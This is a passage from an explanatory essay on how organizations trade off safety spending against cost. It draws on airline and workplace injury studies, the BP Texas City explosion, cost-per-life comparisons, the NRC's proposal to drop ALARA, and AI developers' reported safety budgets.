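In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose counted as accidents only events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Each year's accidents were compared with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue), because a crash could reduce profits in the year it happened. Rose also adjusted for flight length, experience and the general improvement in air safety. An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher could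 expect about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from 15% fewer accidents to slightly more. But the link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the idea that some airlines just have good managers who both make money and prevent accidents. The effect seemed to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample, with no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or those airlines may have found it easier to raise money in a bad year.

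Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched the injury logs of about 25,000 US workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries that caused at least one missed day of work. The average workplace had 353 employees and about 15 injuries a year, so a 5.6% increase is a little under one extra injury a year.

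Injuries followed earlier debt but not later debt, so it is unlikely that injuries were draining money and forcing companies to borrow. Companies choose how much to borrow, however, and one with growing debts may have other troubles, so Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat this result as strong evidence of cause. They also used three events that gave some companies cash, or took it away, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

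- In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose loans happened to fall due at that time.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses.

They estimated from these that a typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) would lower injuries by 8.4–11.9%. The oil test used only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. Still, any other explanation would have to account for all three unrelated events. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports a similar pattern at companies that broke the terms of their loans. Lenders gained the power to press for cost cuts, and injuries and illnesses rose.

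Pressure to produce can reduce safety in good years as well as bad ones. When metal prices rise, a mine earns more, but each hour spent on a safety check also costs it more in lost ore. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at US metal mines rose substantially when world prices did. Injuries fell when an event increased a mine's cash but not the value of digging faster.

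Profit targets are another source of pressure. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared US companies that met or just beat stock analysts' profit forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017), writing for Ozel's university, reports that injury rates were about 12% higher at the companies that met or just beat their forecasts. Poor management alone would not easily explain this, because if it caused both low profits and injuries, the companies that missed their forecasts should have had the worst records.

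Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in spending that managers can postpone. The pattern was weaker where unions were stronger and where injury claims raised a company's insurance premiums more steeply, both of which make injuries harder for a manager to ignore. But companies do not land just above a forecast at random. A rush of late orders could put a company there and also make its workloads heavy, even if its managers never thought about the forecast.

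Peter Madsen found something similar among 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to Brigham Young University, which publicized the study, airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that results differed from the airline's profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding, which suggests that airlines having a terrible year should have been the most dangerous. Perhaps managers cut safety margins most when a small saving decides whether they hit the target.

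Together these studies are strong evidence that safety is related to a company's finances. They are weaker evidence for Reason's claim, because a company that runs short of money also cuts advertising and new machinery. To show that safety is cut disproportionately, researchers would have to compare it with other spending that takes just as long to pay off.

More injuries also don't prove that a company spent less on safety than the benefit justified. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was 6.1% lower with each standard deviation increase in its injury rate, which is weak evidence that some companies did. If the injuries caused that difference, thin safety margins were costing the owners money too. But bad management could cause both the injuries and the low value.

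### Whether safe firms last longer

In *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues (2020) examined 25 years of records from more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon and found that dangerous firms outlasted safe ones. One would expect the reverse if safety paid for itself. The researchers judged safety by insurance claims for disabling injuries, meaning those that kept a worker off the job for at least three days or threatened permanent disability.

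Rosbach reports in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that organizations with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The advantage was greatest for large, old firms. Among firms with more than 100 employees, it held until claims reached about $9 million a quarter, a level hardly any firm will reach. Firms with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing from having claims, and high claims costs were more likely to hurt young, small or fast-growing firms.

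Pagell and colleagues conclude that the market does not produce safe workplaces. But their data cannot explain why firms with claims lasted longer. Saving money on safety is one possible reason. Another is strong demand, which gives a firm more work, and so more accidents, while lowering its risk of bankruptcy. In a metal price boom, for example, high prices would keep mines in business while the extra work led to more injuries.

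Firms that survive longer also have more time to incur a claim. If every firm had a 5% chance of a claim each year, 23% of firms that closed after five years would have had at least one, compared with 64% of firms that lasted twenty. Researchers can account for this by comparing firms of the same age, but adjusting for a full order book is harder.

Random inspections give better evidence of what safety costs, because the inspected firms have not chosen to become safer. California's safety inspectors picked some workplaces in high-injury industries by lottery. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% (margin of error 2% to 18%) and the cost of injuries by 26% (8% to 51%). Levine and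 colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely to close.

The study was not quite a true experiment because Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the inspectors drew names and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor's review rated the paper's causal evidence as moderate. The sample was also too small to rule out the possibility that inspections caused some firms to close. If 1% of firms close each year, each group would lose about 20 firms in five years, and chance could easily make the two totals differ by half a dozen.

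Safety could help a firm in California and hurt one in Oregon if they were buying different amounts of it. An inspector in a dangerous workshop may find a saw without a guard, which costs little to fix. A large firm that wanted no disabling injuries would have to pay for much more. The imaginary plant's first and second reserves differ in the same way.

Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, tested something close to this. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, makes surprise inspections and can fine plants for violations. Watson matched about 3,600 plants that OSHA fined after their first surprise inspection, between 2000 and 2015, to 3,600 similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. About 1% of plants close in a typical year. Plants fined less than $100 per worker became about half a percentage point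 less likely to close each year, while plants with larger fines became about 0.7 points more likely to close.

Watson's explanation is that managers misjudge which precautions pay. Protecting builders from lead often takes little more than laundering their clothes, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Methylene chloride, another chemical common on building sites, requires costly air filters and monitoring, and the average fine is $6,500. A plant required to make a cheap improvement may become more profitable, which would mean its managers had been rejecting safety measures that would have paid for themselves.

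This is the most direct evidence so far that companies make the error Reason's claim implies, but it is shaky. Neither estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and confidentiality rules kept Watson from trying cut-offs other than $100. Plants that earned large fines may also have been in worse shape before the inspector arrived, in ways the matching did not account for.

### Nuclear plants under new owners

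Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, and found that safety had, if anything, improved at the sold reactors. These had fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced considerably more electricity.

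In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that the reason was the owners' interest in output. A nuclear plant is cheap to run once it is built, so every idle day loses the owner a large profit, and a safety incident can mean a long shutdown. Good maintenance therefore protects production as well as people. At the imaginary plant, by contrast, the standby cooling system adds nothing to output in a normal year.

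The improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems in research that uses emergency shutdowns to measure safety, and finds a much smaller effect. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. But neither analysis found the decline critics had predicted, so the case still counts against the idea that profit-seeking owners always sacrifice safety.

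The explanation might not apply elsewhere. Hausman stresses that it depends on a strict regulator who can shut an unsafe plant. Without one, poor safety would barely reduce the owner's output. The incentive may also disappear when a plant is about to close permanently and has no future profits to protect. Nobody can directly measure whether a meltdown became more or less likely. If fifty reactors run for ten years without one, the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.6% per reactor per year.

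### The Texas City refinery

BP acquired a refinery in Texas City, Texas, when it merged with the oil company Amoco in 1999. BP's chief executive soon ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, later used 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents to work out what followed.

The refinery reduced the number of control-room operators in one area from two to one, and in 2003 gave the remaining operator a third unit to run. It cut training, and cost pressure kept it from using simulators to prepare operators for emergencies. Preventive maintenance fell behind. Cost also discouraged managers from replacing an old blowdown drum, a vessel that vented surplus liquid and vapour into the open air, with a flare that would burn them off. The board concluded that a flare would have prevented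 the later disaster or made it much less severe.

BP's staff and consultants reported the damage every year from 2002. That year a new refinery manager found the equipment "in complete decline", and an internal study blamed a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Executives in London received these warnings. In 2004 two accidents killed three workers, and a separate fire cost $30 million. A survey later that year found that workers were exceptionally afraid of a catastrophe and believed that the company rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else. The 2005 safety plan listed "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months" as a key risk. By then, executives had challenged the refineries to cut their budgets by another 25%.

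Maintenance spending rose in 2004, but most of the increase went to environmental requirements and to responding to accidents and breakdowns. The total alone would therefore have given a misleading impression of progress.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives relied too much on injury statistics to judge how safe their sites were. These statistics mostly reflect *personal safety*, the prevention of slips, falls and vehicle accidents, so a good injury record is not evidence of good *process safety*, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. A refinery can reduce falls by giving workers better boots while its level gauges go uncalibrated for years. BP's managers tried to make the site safer between 2002 and 2005, but they worked mostly on personal safety, and process safety continued to deteriorate.

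OSHA had made a similar mistake. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes, according to the board's report, as quoted in Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*.

On 23 March 2005, operators restarted a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. For more than three hours, liquid flowed into a tall tower while the valve that should have drained it stayed shut. By 1 p.m. the liquid had reached 158 feet, when the normal level was six and a half feet. A high-level alarm had failed, and a badly calibrated gauge had shown the level below nine feet and falling. The liquid overflowed into the blowdown drum and shot out of its stack, and an idling pickup truck ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All of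 those killed were in or near temporary trailers that stood as close as 121 feet to the drum.

The same drum had released flammable vapour in at least eight earlier incidents, and the refinery had investigated only three. Abnormally high liquid levels had occurred in almost every start-up of the unit since 2000. In 2003 a hazard review recommended a second operator for start-ups, but managers never provided one.

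The board blamed failings at every level of BP. It found that executives had cut spending without assessing the effect on safety, and it recommended that OSHA require companies to assess that effect before mergers, reorganizations and budget cuts.

At the board's urging, BP also set up and paid for an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel found serious problems with process safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries. According to UPI (2007), Baker said that BP was not the only company with such deficiencies.

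BP cooperated with the investigators, said it would carry out the panel's findings, and promised to eliminate blowdown drums of that kind. It also adopted a policy of keeping trailers out of hazardous areas. But it disputed the role of budget decisions, and a spokesman said BP's own investigation had not named them as a root cause of the accident, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*.

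Some of the neglect was older than BP's cuts. The gauge's settings came from data sheets that probably dated from 1975, and by 2005 a legally required study of the relief valves was 13 years overdue. No inquiry can show what a larger budget would have prevented. But hindsight is less of a problem here than in most disasters, because three years before the explosion BP's own staff had linked the refinery's condition to its spending. The Baker panel also found similar problems at four refineries that had not had such a disaster. This suggests that Texas City was not an isolated bad site, but it also means that a refinery could have those problems for years without blowing up.

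### From injuries to disasters

Most of the company studies count common injuries, which managers can count too. At the average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, somebody gets hurt more than once a month, while the imaginary plant's reserve prevents an accident once in 67 years. Poor feedback should therefore distort decisions about injuries much less than decisions about disasters. If financial pressure raises injuries even when managers get frequent feedback, it may do more harm when they get almost none. This is plausible but unproven, and owners might guard more carefully against an explosion that could ruin them. Texas City also shows that injury counts can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

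Testing the claim directly on disasters would take an enormous amount of data. The table shows roughly how much data a researcher would need to compare two equal groups of workplaces, one of them under financial pressure, and have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level. These figures assume that workplaces in the same group differ only by chance. Real workplaces vary more than that, so real studies need more data.

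| Difference between the groups | Years of operation needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% more injuries, where 15 a year is normal | 110 |
| 10% more of an event that normally happens once a year | 1,650 |
| A hazard rate 10% higher than 0.5% | 330,000 |
| A hazard rate of 2% instead of 0.5% | 900 |

These researchers typically found differences of about 10% in injuries. Detecting the same difference in serious accidents would take 330 years with a thousand plants in each group. Detecting the effect of removing the whole reserve would take about nine years with a hundred plants in each group, but it could be hard to find a hundred owners willing to remove it.

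Airline data come closest to a direct test. Rose's sample contained about 120 fatal accidents, and the estimated link with profits was larger for fatal accidents than for accidents in general, though less precise.

Researchers could also count events that are more serious than a sprained ankle but more common than an explosion, such as emergency shutdowns at reactors or vapour releases at refineries. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the oil industry's trade association and the refinery workers' union to agree on standard indicators of process safety. If each refinery recorded one such event a year, researchers could detect a 10% difference with 1,650 refinery-years in each group instead of 330,000.

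## When protection wins, and when a margin is too large

A rise in accidents after a budget cut does not prove that the cut was wrong, because the money may have done more good elsewhere. Suppose a serious accident at the plant would cost $100 million, counting everybody's losses, instead of $400 million. The reserve would then avoid only $1.5 million a year in expected losses, and would still cost $2 million. The director who wants to drop it would be right, because keeping it would waste $500,000 a year. The hazard rate would still quadruple after the cut, so the accident log would look the same whether an accident cost $100 million or $400 million.

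### How much safety is enough

By the simplest test, used in the plant example, a measure is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it avoids. The test gives no extra weight to a loss too big to absorb, which is reasonable for an insurer covering hundreds of plants but less so for a town with only one. It is also least reliable for the rarest disasters, because their hazard rates are the hardest to estimate.

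Serious accidents often kill people, so the analyst also needs a price for reducing the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the *value of a statistical life*. Analysts have not always used this measure. Vaupel (1981) found 24 analyses that put a dollar value on lives, of which 15 used the earnings that people lose by dying early and only seven used what people would pay to reduce a risk. The values ran from $55,000 to $7 million, so whether a guard rail seemed worth its cost could depend on which value the analyst chose.

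This method counts a thousand deaths in one explosion the same as a thousand deaths in separate car crashes, which is debatable. Anyone who thinks losing a whole town is worse has to add something to the figure.

British law deliberately favours protection. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 ruling, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The law sets no numerical threshold, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public.

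The table applies a limit of three to the plant. It assumes that a second reserve, like the first, would remove three-quarters of the remaining risk for $2 million a year.

| Measure | Loss avoided per year | Cost divided by benefit | Plain cost-benefit test | British test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reserve, $400 million accident | $6 million | 0.3 | Buy | Buy |
| First reserve, $100 million accident | $1.5 million | 1.3 | Refuse | Buy |
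| Second reserve, $400 million accident | $1.5 million | 1.3 | Refuse | Buy |
| Second reserve, $100 million accident | $0.4 million | 5.3 | Refuse | Refuse |

Under the British test, the director would have to keep a reserve that costs more than it is expected to save. This makes sense if companies tend to underestimate danger or leave some of the harm out of their calculations. The test does not help with a danger that the engineers have not thought of, because their estimate includes no harm from it to multiply by three.

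### The price of a year of life

If organizations applied any of these tests consistently, they would pay similar amounts to prevent similar harm. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), Tengs and colleagues collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States, adjusted them to make them comparable, and expressed each as a net cost per year of life saved.

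The median measure cost $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing fatal injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. At those medians, the money that saves one year of life through toxin control would save 58 years through injury prevention. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

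One of the expensive measures controlled radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. According to NCPA, a think tank that summarized Tengs's work, it cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life a decade, which comes to at least $28 million per life.

Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, later estimated that shifting money among 185 measures to where it did the most good would save another 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder".

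Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked whether regulators had implemented the measures. Nine of the ten most expensive were toxin controls, and regulators had implemented none of the nine. Nobody had proposed the most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills that would have cost $99 billion per year of life saved. Of the 90 environmental measures in the later study, the Environmental Protection Agency had implemented 11.

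This matters because moving money can save lives only if someone is already spending it. Tengs said that the later study treated only 20 of its 185 measures as wholly unused, so it must have counted at least 59 of the unimplemented environmental measures as partly in use. Tengs explained that some measures might be in use without a regulation. Heinzerling thought companies were unlikely to adopt such expensive measures voluntarily.

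Some of the spread came from disagreement between analysts. The list included two estimates for the same ban on a type of foam insulation, $11,000 and $220,000 per year of life. The calculations also left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to ecosystems, which are among the main reasons for controlling toxins.

Tengs and Graham also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which lowers the calculated value of any measure against cancers that take decades to develop. Over long periods, discounting can make even catastrophes look trivial. At 5%, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today.

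This criticism seriously weakens the 60,200 figure. The wide spread in costs probably holds up, since differences between analysts would not obviously raise the median for toxins and lower the median for injuries. But the spread describes measures that regulators could have chosen. The Environmental Protection Agency rejected many of the least cost-effective ones, often because they cost too much, so the list is partly evidence that the agency was avoiding excessive protection.

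### After a frightening accident

Reason expected managers to move money towards safety after an accident or a bad scare. People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can remember one, and a recent disaster is easy to remember. They also react to the kind of harm. In surveys by Paul Slovic and colleagues, the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Nuclear power scored high on dread, though experts thought it caused few deaths.

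After an accident, officials also have reason to fear refusing a safety measure, because they may have to defend the refusal at an inquiry. Nobody can name the patients who would have lived if the money spent on safety had gone to a hospital instead, so people now overlook the harm of too much protection.

Some of the extra spending is justified, because one accident is much stronger evidence of danger than one quiet year is of safety. But organizations make a mistake when they buy whatever looks like a response to the last disaster without checking how much it would reduce the risk of the next one.

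After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors, and the government greatly expanded its force of armed air marshals. Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared the two measures in 2008. They assumed that without better security, similar attacks would kill an average of 300 people a year, roughly a repeat of 2001 every decade. They estimated that the doors, which cost about $40 million a year, saved 50 lives a year, or $800,000 per life. The marshals cost about $900 million a year and saved an estimated five lives a year, or $180 million per life.

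Stewart and Mueller had to use judgement to estimate how well each measure worked, and cost per life saved leaves out the economic damage that another attack would do. Still, the marshals would have to be 18 times as effective to bring their cost down to $10 million per life saved. The doors saved lives at a low cost, so spending after a disaster isn't always wasteful.

### When a backup adds little

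A company can also spend a lot on protection that barely works. The plant's standby cooling system is a form of *redundancy*, a second component that takes over if the first fails. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety. They would rather remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. If that isn't possible, they would simplify the system or make mistakes harder to commit, for example by using plugs that fit only the right socket.

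Redundancy works best when components fail at random and independently. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one.

Suppose, for illustration, that a standby pump fails to start 1 time in 100, and one-tenth of those failures have a cause that would disable every pump at once, such as contaminated fuel. With one pump, the plant has no standby cooling 1 time in 100. A second pump reduces that to about 1 in 925. A third reduces it only to about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. The third pump costs as much as the second but removes only about 7% of the remaining risk, compared with 89% for the second.

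Extra equipment can also cause accidents. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can encourage people to take risks. Dulac and colleagues write that the decision to launch *Challenger* relied partly on a second O-ring, which failed when the first one did.

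A backup also doesn't help when every component does its job but the design is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, the movement produced a signal that its software treated as a landing. The software shut off the engines, and the lander crashed.

Dulac and colleagues don't give cost figures for their ranking, which they take from an earlier book by Leveson. They accept that redundancy can work well in simple systems whose parts have few effects on each other. Removing a hazard is also much easier at the design stage than in a plant that has been running for twenty years. But neither the director nor the engineers have asked the question their argument suggests, which is whether a redesign could remove the need for the $2 million annual reserve. A $15 million redesign that made overheating impossible would cost less than eight years of the reserve, and would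 leave later managers with no crew or monthly test to cut.

### The US radiation rule

US nuclear regulation provides a live dispute about whether a safety margin is too large. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, to revise its regulations with the aim of building far more nuclear power. The order told it to reconsider two ideas:

- The *linear no-threshold model* assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose of radiation, and that no dose is too small to matter.
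- "As low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive materials to take reasonable steps to reduce doses even when they are already below the legal limit.

The order stated that these ideas "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results", as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported.

The gap between actual doses and the legal limit is a safety margin, and ALARA discourages companies from using it up. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove the principle from its regulations. Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that under the proposal, the limit for the public would stay at 100 millirem a year above background radiation, but operators would not have to try to reduce doses below 25 millirem. The present target for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem. An average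 American receives about 620 millirem a year from natural and man-made sources combined.

The NRC's main complaint is that ALARA has no clear stopping point. Companies vary widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and most set the figure well above the NRC's own. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist, told Pappas that people drove doses as low as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost". Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the proposal in *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* by appealing to science and "decades of operating experience".

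That experience comes from plants that were following ALARA, so it is weak evidence about plants that are not. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer whom Pappas also interviewed, pointed out that public doses are now well below 25 millirem but was not sure they would stay there without pressure from the regulator. The stakes are higher for workers, whose limit is 5,000 millirem a year. The epidemiologist David Richardson calculated that a worker who received that dose every year of a career would have a 20% higher lifetime risk of cancer. The limit is not new, so workers already depend heavily on whatever keeps their actual doses below it.

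The two sides disagree less about the science than the order suggests. The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support. It also cites an analysis that concluded any safe threshold would be no higher than 1,000 millirem. In 2021 it rejected petitions to drop ALARA, saying the principle required only reasonable measures. It still describes the principle that way, but now believes that companies and inspectors apply it too strictly.

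Nieh told reporters that exposure standards were not changing, according to McDermott (2026) in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*. This is true of the basic limits, but the NRC's proposal would also let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses over several years stayed low enough, and would let companies apply for higher public limits case by case.

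The NRC expects the change to save industry, state regulators and itself about $10.5 million a year. It also estimates that 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Over seventy years that dose adds up to 7,000 millirem, so each 1,000 millirem adds about 0.05 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, sparing one person 1,000 millirem is worth roughly $5,000.

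On these figures, the change is worthwhile unless it adds more than about 2.1 million millirem a year across everyone exposed. That is one extra millirem each for 2.1 million people, and one millirem is less than a third of the dose from a flight across the United States. If companies keep operating as before, the extra dose could easily be below that total, but some of the savings would disappear too. Pappas also notes that the industry's share of the savings, $9.53 million a year, is tiny when one plant can cost over $30 billion, so it is unlikely to get many reactors built.

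There is fairly good evidence that companies overspend on reducing the smallest doses, since their own figures exceed the regulator's, but much weaker evidence that doses will stay low without ALARA. The NRC could have kept ALARA and capped the price anyone had to pay under it, but it concluded that clarifying the principle would not solve the problem for long.

The comment period ended in August, and the rule could take effect in early 2027 if the commission finalizes it, according to ASNT, a society for non-destructive testing specialists. *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that companies could keep their current radiation programs. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, McDermott reports.

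Under the same order, the commission finalized a rule in October 2026 that lets companies support licence applications with test data from government demonstration reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026) describes it as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Applicants must still identify differences that could affect safety.

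In November the commission announced that its independent advisory committee on reactor safety would concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This is a sensible use of scarce experts if the designs they skip are routine. NASA similarly judged shuttle flights to be routine, though it had much less experience with them than the nuclear industry has with its older designs.

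### Which way the error runs

Four conditions help predict whether an organization will buy too little protection or too much. No study described here tests them together, so their relative importance is unknown.

Frequent feedback tends to correct both errors, as it can with airlines' reserve fuel. When accidents are decades apart, the budget goes uncorrected for a long time, and the other conditions matter more.

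The level of protection also depends on who bears the loss. Managers and companies that would escape most of the cost of an accident are likely to buy too little protection. A regulator is likely to demand too much, because it will be blamed for an accident but does not pay for the precautions. The NRC is currently unusual among regulators because the president has ordered it to consider their cost.

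Spending on protection falls as memories of the last accident fade, and overspending is most likely in the first months or years after a disaster. Protection can stay high for much longer when the danger is vivid. People still dread radiation after decades without a disaster, while hardly anyone worries about a worn pump or an overdue inspection.

All four conditions suggest that the imaginary plant will have too little protection. Its managers get almost no feedback on the reserve, much of the loss would fall on other people, it has never had a serious accident, and a standby cooling system is dull.

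Conditions can differ between hazards at the same site. A nuclear plant could spend too much on avoiding the last few millirem of radiation, which workers' badges measure and neighbours fear, and too little on maintaining a backup generator. The total safety budget would not show either error, and a manager who found them could make the site safer without spending more.

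## What AI developers spend on safety

Even the size of an AI developer's safety budget is hard to find. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a partial figure. In the week of 13–20 July, safety research used about 6% of the company's *R&D compute*, the computing power a developer uses for research and development rather than for serving customers.

A *safety share* is the part of a stated total that goes to safety work. The percentage is clear only if the total is named, because 6% of R&D compute is not the same as 6% of all compute, of staff or of money.

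### How Anthropic counted

The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic released the document days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, which would matter if companies ever had to prove that they had slowed down.

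Anthropic's 6% figure excludes research that makes models both safer and more capable, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It also excludes the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse. Both omissions lower the figure, which the company calls conservative.

Anthropic also cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share of compute spent on safety is a poor measure of overall effort. Suppose a developer has 100 researchers, 30 of them in safety, and each safety researcher uses a tenth as much compute as each of the others. Safety would then have 30% of the researchers but about 4% of the compute.

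A single week may also be unusual. If a large training run had raised Anthropic's R&D compute by half that week, the same safety work would have made up 4% of the total. When the company counted only the R&D that AI carried out, the safety share of compute was about 12%. Anthropic describes these measures as prototypes and plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check them.

### People, papers and money

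Outsiders have mostly had to rely on indirect measures of what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI spend on safety. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, publish company-wide research and development spending, but those figures include much work unrelated to AI.

One way to gauge spending on safety is to count the people who work on it. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. Calculating their share of the workforce also requires the total number of staff, since 300 people would be 10% of a company of 3,000 but 1% of an industry of 30,000.

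Olson also compared investment in safety roles with the money going into more powerful systems, and thought it looked like "a rounding error". But almost any group of employees looks small next to what these companies spend on chips. The research group Epoch AI broke down spending at three developers for which it could find enough data:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
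|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

Even if a third of Z.ai's payroll went to safety researchers, their pay would be less than 8% of the company's spending.

The breakdown has no line for safety. A safety researcher's salary counts as staff and their experiments count as R&D compute, so readers couldn't tell from the table if a company had doubled its safety work. The Anthropic column is also less reliable than the others because Epoch AI estimated it from press reports, while the two Chinese companies had to publish their accounts when they went public.

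Based on the table, if Anthropic's July 2026 share of 6% had applied throughout 2025, safety research would have used roughly $250 million of compute, or 2.5% of the company's total spending. This estimate for safety research doesn't include salaries.

Publications are easier to count than people or money. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model estimated from each title whether the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The safety share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell clearly at Anthropic, which surprised Finke given Anthropic's reputation as the safety company. Finke left out Meta and xAI, partly because they lack a comparable list of publications.

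Readers soon pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke had not searched, and that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its main AI models. The most serious objection was that developers keep most of their capabilities research secret. If 6% of a company's research is about safety, and it publishes all of that but only a tenth of the rest, 39% of its publications will be about safety. The trends could therefore reflect changes in what companies are willing to publish. Finke agreed to add the missing Anthropic posts in a second version, and had already described the link between publications and actual effort as dubious.

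### Safety work or product work?

An auditor with full access to a company's records would still have to decide which work counts as safety. For example, developers train language models to follow instructions by collecting ratings of their answers and training them to give more of the kind that score well. This makes a model safer because it is less likely to delete files that nobody asked it to touch. It also makes the model easier to sell for the same reason, so an accountant could legitimately record the cost of the training as safety or as product development.

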